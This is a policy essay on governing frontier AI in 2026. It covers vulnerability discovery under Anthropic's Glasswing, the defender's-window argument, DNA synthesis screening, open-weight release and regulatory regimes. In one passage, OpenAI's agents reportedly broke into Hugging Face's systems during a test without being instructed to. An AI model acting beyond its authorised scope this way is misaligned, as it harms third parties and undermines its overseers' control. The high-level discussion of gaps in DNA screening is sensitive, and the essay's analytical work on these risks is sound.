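Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and its own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October, according to company figures reported by CNA. More than 33,000 have been rated high or critical so far. The partner figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. There is no public list that would let outsiders check the figure.

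Open-source software provides a better test because Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found there. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, analysed the September figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers November. The table adds the Cloud Security Alliance's count for May. "Reported" includes flaws that maintainers have since fixed.

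| Date (2026) | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Listed as fixed | Fixed, as share of reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

VulnCheck calculates a fix rate of 0.6 percent by dividing the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates. This is unfair to the maintainers, who never heard about most of those candidates. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and that its own staff were the bottleneck (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The share of reported flaws that were fixed is a fairer measure, and it is still very low.

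The ledger may also omit some fixes. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a higher figure from the company, with maintainers having patched 629 of 5,087 flaws, or about 12 percent. Some of the difference could come from projects that repair flaws without announcing it, which Anthropic had said in May was causing it to undercount.

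The 94.2 percent accuracy rate on Anthropic's dashboard also needs care because it covers only the 6,376 findings that outside reviewers had checked, of which 6,009 were real, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The rate may not hold for the other 31,590. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. VulnCheck traces those reports to OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers before any human has reviewed them. By contrast, in a European review that used models from OpenAI and others, maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 issues they assessed, according to OpenAI's account of a report by ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service.

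Models also tend to overrate the severity of the flaws they find. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that reviewers checked 1,752 suspected open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were high or critical.

VulnCheck's most independent number is its own count of CVEs, the public identifiers for known software flaws. The company credits Anthropic with 442 this year, about 0.5 percent of all those published, and knows of only two that attackers have used. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but attacks would also be rare if defenders fixed the flaws before criminals found them. Two in 442 isn't an unusually low share, either. Only about 200 of this year's roughly 95,000 CVEs, a smaller share, are on the US government's list of exploited flaws, according to Hackaday's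 *This Week In Security* (2026), although the government and VulnCheck keep different lists.

Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. By then they had patched only 75 of the 530 it had disclosed to them, so the average presumably reflects the flaws that were patched quickly.

Companies that own their code have moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google has patched 62 flaws the model found in Chrome. Early access has clearly helped with software of this kind, since both companies have paid engineers and can update most users' browsers automatically.

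### OpenAI's blueprint and the defender's window

OpenAI's policy blueprint *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a meaningful advantage that may not last. Greg Brockman had already used the phrase in *The Defender's Window*, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was not misuse, but OpenAI treats it as a preview of what attackers will soon be able to do.

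In its blueprint, OpenAI proposes giving defenders advanced AI before strong offensive abilities become widely available. It also wants governments to require the companies that build, host and deploy models, along with their users, to secure the systems they control. It calls for work on older problems too, such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI supports testing before release and presents these measures as an addition to it.

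OpenAI's *Defense Factory* argues that defenders are ahead for two reasons. They can show an AI agent their own source code, and they have frontier models while attackers have to rely on open-weight ones. The first reason doesn't apply to open-source software, because attackers can read that code too. OpenAI cites an estimate that open-source code underpins 70 to 90 percent of modern software. For much of the world's software, then, the defenders' advantage depends on having better models than attackers can get.

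Nobody has shown how large that advantage is. OpenAI illustrates the window with a chart of defenders' abilities rising to meet the frontier, but notes on the chart that the curves are neither measurements nor forecasts. The company also sells the products it wants defenders to use.

Others without that interest agree that time is short. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models capable of serious attacks were only months from being widely available, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The US National Academies also think restricted access may give defenders more time, but they expect lasting security to depend more on resilient systems, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*.

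### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The Glasswing figures suggest that a head start can produce more reports than maintainers can handle. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security operations from 17 September to 6 October to give people a rest. Unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in that ecosystem, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026).

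A backlog is also a risk because thousands of reports of unfixed flaws are worth stealing. Even finished patches create some danger, because attackers can study a patch to learn what was wrong and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Google found at least one operation in which an AI agent did this with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

Even large software companies can be slow to install fixes. A researcher at Anthropic reported a serious flaw in Linux, and Linux developers had fixed the main versions by mid-October. Hackaday reports that the companies behind two major distributions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed them as vulnerable on 31 October.

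Supporters reply that AI can speed up repair as well as discovery. Anthropic includes a proposed patch with its reports where it can, and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. This shortens the wait but leaves customers to find out whether a patch breaks something.

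They can also argue that the flaws would exist whether or not defenders looked for them. Growing evidence suggests that keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect against its discovery for long. The developers of OpenSSH, which secures remote logins, have several times seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that an AI tool had already identified. For the same reason, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it goes public. Anthropic concedes that this may put more pressure on maintainers. It will allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

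The reply makes a convincing case for searching for flaws, but it doesn't justify searching everywhere at once. A programme might achieve more by sending maintainers fewer and better reports, starting with the most exposed software, and paying for the repairs than by trying to find as many flaws as possible. The share of serious flaws that users have patched would be a better measure of success than the number found.

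### Those outside the circle

About 200 organisations had joined or been invited to join Glasswing by June. Most hospitals, water companies, town councils and national governments were not among them. OpenAI's plans for government access referred to "the US and its allies", and nearly all the agencies it names as users are in Europe.

Supporters answer that these organisations don't need the model to benefit from it. When Google repairs Chrome, a clinic in Malawi gets the same update as a bank in New York. This is a good answer for common software on up-to-date machines, but it doesn't help with old equipment that nobody updates or a records system that a local contractor wrote for one health ministry. Those systems stay exposed until someone with access to a strong model examines them, and an attacker could do so first.

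OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. More than 120 companies have signed an open letter asking AI developers to give poorly funded infrastructure operators access and training, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*. But access alone does little for an organisation with no security staff. Toby Murray argues in *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks* that defenders should first know what systems they have and be able to patch them reliably.

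Critics also object to private companies deciding who counts as a defender. A company may favour its customers, or people who resemble the security workers it already knows. An independent researcher with a record of past discoveries can qualify for Anthropic's lowest tier, but cannot apply to the Red Team tier. Governments can also cut off defenders' access, as the June order against Mythos 5 did.

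Some strictness is justified because each new member is another organisation whose accounts a criminal could steal and whose employees could misuse the model. OpenAI accepts more of this risk because it thinks everyone should have tools to protect themselves, not just governments and large organisations. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address much of the complaint about favouritism without opening the most dangerous tier to everyone. Whether a government should write those criteria is part of the wider dispute over who sets the standard.

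### Biology has no quick patch

In biology, the defenders include vaccine developers, public health laboratories and companies that screen DNA orders, and early access would help them in different ways.

Screening companies would probably benefit fastest. They could use a model to look for dangerous orders that their software misses, and then update the software. Detection researchers could use one to design tests for whole families of viruses, or to pick out unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage. Vaccine developers could search for parts of a virus that rarely change, which make good targets for a vaccine against many strains.

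A better vaccine candidate or diagnostic test protects nobody until it has gone through trials, manufacturing and distribution. These steps are slow, so developers would have to keep the model's most dangerous biological abilities from the public for years. Such a long delay is hard to reconcile with Toner's argument that these abilities spread quickly once someone has shown they are possible.

Early access is also harder to contain in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can limit the model to its own code, but a vaccine researcher needs the same knowledge that the safeguards are meant to restrict. A developer would therefore need to give access to fewer biologists and vet them more carefully.

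These problems weaken Toner's broader argument less than they weaken the case for early access. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. Defenders can begin most of the biological measures she lists, such as stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring, without a frontier model.

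## The view that models should spread and the defences lie elsewhere

People who hold the third view would let developers release capable models, including as open weights. They would rely mainly on defences that an attacker faces whichever model they use, such as a DNA supplier's checks or a hospital's software updates.

### The case against a release gate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have set out the argument in detail. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposed resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Their follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains why they distrust limits on the models themselves: "Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint."

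Like Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments could partly control because enriched uranium is hard to get. They think the best AI models are at most a few months ahead of what anyone can obtain. To make a restriction last, a government would have to extend it to open-weight models, then to paid access, and perhaps to the publication of research. If cheaper training undid the restriction anyway, a society that had relied on it instead of preparing would suffer more damage.

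They also point out that governments have misjudged the danger of a technology before. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But encryption mainly protects the person using it, whereas a model that can break into networks is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

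Narayanan and Kapoor's closer parallel is with fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws at a scale no human can match and have been free to download for years, yet defenders have gained more from them than attackers have. This is decent evidence that open tools can favour defence. However, turning a fuzzer's crash report into an attack usually takes an expert, and a model that could both find flaws and exploit them for a novice would be a bigger change. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a rough transition, as in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

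Other objections to a gate are about power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 open letter that publishing weights keeps a few companies from controlling AI, although a year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it published. A large developer can afford months of testing more easily than a university or a start-up can, so a gate could protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Foreign users also worry about losing access. The June order against Fable 5 cut off customers around the world, most of whom could not vote for the government that issued it. Nobody can cut off a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. That is the main attraction of open weights for the hospital, although supporters of a gate fear them because no one can recall them.

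Having a model's weights, rather than only renting access, also lets scientists study how it works, retrain it on patient records that must not leave the building, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. A strict gate would prevent this for every model above the threshold.

A pre-release standard for general-purpose models would also not cover specialised ones. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 percent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

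Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject every measure before release. They regard voluntary testing as a mild step that could give defenders some time. They ask for stronger justification when a restriction responds to harm that has not yet happened, burdens people other than the culprits, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A release standard that a legislature had debated and passed would avoid the last problem but not the other two.

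### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

The most developed defence outside the model is *synthesis screening*, which means checking orders for custom-made DNA. Researchers routinely send a supplier the sequence they want and receive the DNA by post. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen needs such DNA, so controlling its supply could help prevent misuse.

Staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening, compared the screening of DNA orders with more than 200 other possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets. None looked as promising, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), their report for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Unlike an order for pipettes, which reveals almost nothing about the buyer's intentions, an order for DNA shows exactly what the buyer wants to make.

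The supplier first checks that the customer exists, works where they claim to, has a plausible reason to do this research and is not on a sanctions list. US health department guidance, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends verifying everyone who will receive a dangerous sequence, not only the person who pays for it.

Software then compares the order with a database of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Vaccine developers also order such sequences, and harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous relatives, so a match does not prove bad intent. An expert therefore investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, a step Gammack describes from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier then fills or refuses the order, and can report a suspicious buyer to the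 authorities.

Checking customers is the expensive part. IFP cites a study in which a customer check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, for a product that typically costs $70 to $210. Even the higher figure is affordable, but a supplier that skips the check can undercut one that does it.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that they account for about 80 percent of the world market. IFP's goal is for 80 percent of companies to screen by 2030. The share of companies matters more than the share of sales, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, however little it sells. Sentinel Bio staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and no one asked them any questions.

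In IFP's model of an attacker who orders repeatedly, screening achieves little until more than half of companies take part, after which the benefit grows quickly. In a simplified version with invented figures, the attacker picks suppliers at random, 80 percent of them screen, and screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. Each order then fails 72 percent of the time, but an attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed. If each failure has a 50 percent chance of ending in arrest or discouragement, the attacker succeeds 44 percent of the time. If only 40 percent of suppliers screen, that rises to 78 percent.

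On these assumptions the improvement is large, but so is the remaining risk. Screening therefore depends heavily on police acting on reports and on attackers being too afraid to order. On deterrence, IFP points to hidden radio trackers for cars, which sharply reduced theft in American cities although fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. But deterrence probably works less well on someone planning a mass killing, who needs to succeed only once and may not care about being caught afterwards, than on a car thief, who has to avoid arrest over many thefts.

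### What screening misses

Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, and AI design tools can produce proteins that resemble them less. A study in *Science* found that tools from about 2023 could already disguise dangerous sequences this way. Developers have since updated the screening software, and laboratory tests on harmless proteins suggested that redesigned proteins often stop working. For these reasons, IFP did not consider this the most pressing problem in June.

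Screening is supposed to outlast restrictions on models, but within half a year, by November, its own funders had to change their strategy. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) write for Sentinel Bio that AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate unless they are updated. They add that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because there are new ways of assembling DNA. They remain optimistic about better software, but say they would give screening a lower priority if technology overtook it.

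Short pieces of DNA are harder to judge than whole genes because each contains less information. Up to five times as many companies make them. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so companies have to share information to recognise a suspicious pattern across several suppliers. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the user's own laboratory, avoid the mail-order check. An insider at a respected institution may pass the customer check, and some routes to a dangerous pathogen don't involve synthetic DNA at all.

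### Screening standards and law in late 2026

Gene synthesis suppliers have many shared tools but few legal duties. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, a voluntary standard for synthetic genes that includes biosecurity screening. NTI and the World Economic Forum began developing the *Common Mechanism*, free screening software that IBBIS, a Geneva-based body, now maintains. A separate consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk so that companies can use the same definition of danger.

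On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy for federally funded research. It replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers simply declared that they screened. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

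The biggest gap in the US policy on synthetic DNA is that it doesn't cover private buyers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also thinks the 50-nucleotide limit leaves a weakness, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that, for benchtop machines already in use, the policy only encourages manufacturers to take them back. Both criticisms appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*.

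NIST has to write the standards and test the screeners, but its funding for this is not assured. The old framework had similar trouble. Suppliers were due to start screening on 13 October for what a sequence does rather than what it resembles, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that the promised guidance had not appeared.

Certification may also help attackers find suppliers that don't screen. Researchers must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, so an attacker presumably can too, and IFP had warned that public lists of screening companies show which ones to avoid. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove most of this problem.

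The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January with Senator Amy Klobuchar's support, would create that duty. It would cover every company that sells to US customers and require audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies have an interest in rules that apply to DNA sellers rather than to themselves, but the manufacturers were asking to be regulated themselves. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress.

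Other jurisdictions are at an earlier stage:

- In the EU, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes screening requirements. The proposal's text, which the Council of the EU has published, complains that national rules are "divergent or absent". Full negotiations had not begun by June, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*.
- Britain issued guidance in 2024. In August ministers were considering an amendment to existing law that would require screening, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.
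- China has about a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA, more than any other country. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, makes buyers register purchases of equipment and biological agents on a government list and bars individuals from owning them. The law itself does not tell DNA suppliers to screen every order. IFP credits leading Chinese suppliers with significant steps of their own.

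American rules may have some effect abroad before these countries act. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market. IFP found a German supplier that had started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

### Detecting and surviving an outbreak

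If someone releases a pathogen, the next defence is to notice it quickly. Doctors may recognise a new disease only after several patients have the same unexplained illness, when it has already spread. Laboratories can look for it earlier by sequencing the genetic material in sewage or in samples from air travellers. If infections double every four days, detecting the outbreak twelve days sooner means there are one-eighth as many to deal with. Britain adopted a new approach to this kind of monitoring in July, in the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

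Protective equipment is useful because it works even when the pathogen is unknown. A well-fitting respirator filters a new airborne virus as well as a familiar one, and hospitals can store reusable respirators for years. Air filters and better ventilation take longer to install, but they protect everyone in a building, including people who won't wear a mask.

In 2021, the G7 countries backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, compared with about eleven months for Covid-19. An unchecked outbreak would still double 25 times in 100 days at the rate above, so masks, clean air and distancing would have to slow it until doses arrived. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of Covid-19 vaccines, according to IFP.

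Governments have begun to apply AI to these problems. In October the British government announced a laboratory to do this, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, because both would also help against a natural pandemic.

### Software that is harder to break into

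Fixing flaws one by one leaves the cause of many of them in place. *Secure by design* means building software so that whole classes of flaw can't occur, and shipping it with safe settings on by default. For example, many serious flaws come from mistakes in how a program handles memory, which some programming languages prevent. Google reported in 2024 that such mistakes had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 percent in about five years, after it began writing more new code in those languages. A better model doesn't help an attacker exploit flaws that have been eliminated. But the change took even a rich company years, and most organisations can't rewrite software they bought from someone else.

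The law can require manufacturers to do some of this work. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of connected products to build in security and supply updates, with most obligations applying from December 2027.

Free software needs money as well as rules. When researchers found a severe flaw in OpenSSL in 2014, the project had one full-time developer and about $2,000 a year in donations, even though it helped secure much of the world's web traffic. Regular funding would pay maintainers to redesign weak code, review changes and answer the many AI-written reports they receive.

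Faster patching and recovery limit the damage when prevention fails. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, two months after Microsoft released a fix. Automatic updates would have protected many of them. If some machines can't be updated, a hospital can disconnect them from the rest of its network, keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and practise working without computers. Narayanan and Kapoor would also pay experts to find flaws in schools, power grids and small government agencies, which seldom have their own security staff.

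### Slow, underfunded and mostly voluntary

Most of these defences would not yet exist if open models gave novices serious help with a biological weapon next year. Full enforcement of the new US screening policy is almost a year away, and IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, none of them on benchtop machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is partly political. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order, but resilience requires legislatures to find money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of hospitals and utilities to change how they work. They concede that the US government is not good at this. Suppliers also have little reason to screen on their own, since they would pay for it while everyone benefits. IFP cites a British estimate that mandatory screening would return £3.50 to society for every £1 spent.

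Supporters reply that every other view needs the same defences. A release gate can fail through a jailbreak, a theft or a rival's open model, and a head start for defenders eventually ends. Clean air and well-maintained software still protect people after that. They also protect against natural epidemics and attackers who don't use AI, so the money isn't wasted if fears about AI prove exaggerated.

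This reply is a convincing reason to pay for the defences now, whatever happens to the models, but a less convincing reason to drop security standards for their release. The people who know screening best don't treat it as a substitute for those standards. IFP describes screening as a way to gain time for vaccines and protective equipment, and also supports delaying bad actors' access to the most dangerous AI capabilities.

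The case for open release is therefore strongest where outside defences already exist, or where an equally capable model is already free to download. Both conditions can be checked. For the defences, a government could measure what share of DNA suppliers catch a test order, or how quickly hospitals install urgent security fixes, and allow the release of more capable open-weight models as those figures improve.

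## Who should set the standard: companies, governments, coalitions or a world body

At present, the developer usually decides when the measures taken before wide release are good enough. A company knows its own model best and can rewrite a threshold in a week, but it also decides whether it has passed, as OpenAI did with Astra. The alternatives are voluntary review by a national government, binding law, a coalition or industry body, and an institution linked to the United Nations. They differ most in whom they bind and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

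### Voluntary review in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires officials to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA director then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

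A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building will qualify. If it will, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. The public may wait longer than 30 days.

An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. A month is enough to run automated hacking tests many times, but it is short for tests that involve people, such as trials of whether a model helps novices do better in a laboratory, which can take months. The short period matters less for this order than it might for a later one, because the order's test covers only cyber abilities and its text does not mention biology. The government's AI testing centre at NIST has examined some models' biological abilities since 2024, but under separate voluntary agreements.

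Much of the rest of the order is about defence. The Treasury has to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which patches are most urgent. This could help with the large number of reports that Project Glasswing produced. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

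The best argument for this arrangement is that intelligence agencies know things developers don't, such as which networks foreign hackers are probing and how well those networks would withstand an attack. A developer also can't train its model to pass a test it has never seen. Most of the leading developers are American, so one government can examine most frontier models early without negotiating a treaty. Washington also moved quickly, finishing the framework only two months after the order.

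Secrecy also has drawbacks. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that analysed the order for clients, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. A foreign developer would have to hand its model to an American spy agency, and its own government might well forbid that. These problems make the order a poor template for an international standard, even if it works well in the United States.

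The order imposes no requirements on developers, and Section 3(c) prohibits reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Participation is voluntary, but the law firm Ropes & Gray expects companies to face pressure to join, because when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, others tend to judge the remaining companies by it.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House finished the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. The order classifies the test but not the framework. A White House official told reporters that the government didn't have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

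Outsiders know about the framework from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk". Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies review it, and the developer keeps it in a high-security environment where even its own employees have limited access.

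Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. If so, the government reviews only models that developers could still withdraw, even though open-weight models cannot be recalled after release. The review would also miss the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although their developers were never likely to join a voluntary American scheme. Some observers think the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others argue that it could push customers towards closed models that look government-approved. Nolan reports that even companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model.

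Critics with different politics dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency.

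### Whether the review amounts to a licence

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the fullest version of Thierer's charge, from the left. Ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

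These events are good evidence that the government influenced when two leading companies could release their models. They are weaker evidence about the framework, because officials did not finish it until August, and the action against Anthropic rested on export-control powers that existed before the order. A better test will come when the government asks a company in the programme to delay a launch. If the company refuses and suffers no consequences, the review is voluntary.

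The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it objects that a president could use an unpublished process to favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. It wants Congress to write a temporary power to restrict models into law, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Supporters and opponents of strict release standards have equal reason to want this, because a secret decision is hard to check whether it approves a model or blocks it.

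### Binding law in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding binding law that now applies to frontier models. It covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the South Korean threshold.

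The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A code of practice explains how to do this and names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also commit to releasing a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

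The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in revenue could owe up to €1.5 billion.

Binding law has two advantages over a voluntary review. A company that spends money on safeguards knows its rivals must do so too, and a court can overrule an official who applies the law unfairly. The EU AI Act covers open-weight models. It exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

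Even so, the Act lets a developer assess its own model and release it without outside approval, so the Commission will often act only after the model is on the market. That may be soon enough for a hosted model, but an order to recall published weights would achieve little. The Act also applies only in Europe, so a company can avoid it by keeping a model out of the European market. Meta withheld a version of its Llama models from Europe in 2024, citing uncertainty about European rules. When a company does this, Europeans lose the benefits of the model but remain exposed to anyone elsewhere who misuses it.

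American states rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

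California leaves companies to set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks them, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The company can still weaken the promise, provided it publishes and explains the change. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent for such a company than the fine.

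The California law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. For cyberattacks, the definition refers to a model acting without meaningful human oversight. It may therefore exclude attacks in which a criminal directs the model step by step, which is the ordinary form of cyber misuse.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the state moved closer to California's approach, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI statute.

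Federal action could make these laws unenforceable. Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing agencies to challenge state AI rules, and in March the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray. A single standard would spare companies from tracking fifty sets of rules. But if Congress overrode the state laws without imposing duties of its own, the United States would have no binding law on frontier models.

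### A standards body or a network of institutes

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. The case for such a body is that it can hire people who understand the models, pay them well, and revise a test faster than a legislature can amend a law. It can also admit members from several countries without waiting for a treaty.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up something similar, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades its members' plants. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs and embarrass its managers in front of their peers. The institute cannot shut a plant down, but operators take its advice more seriously because they know a federal regulator can.

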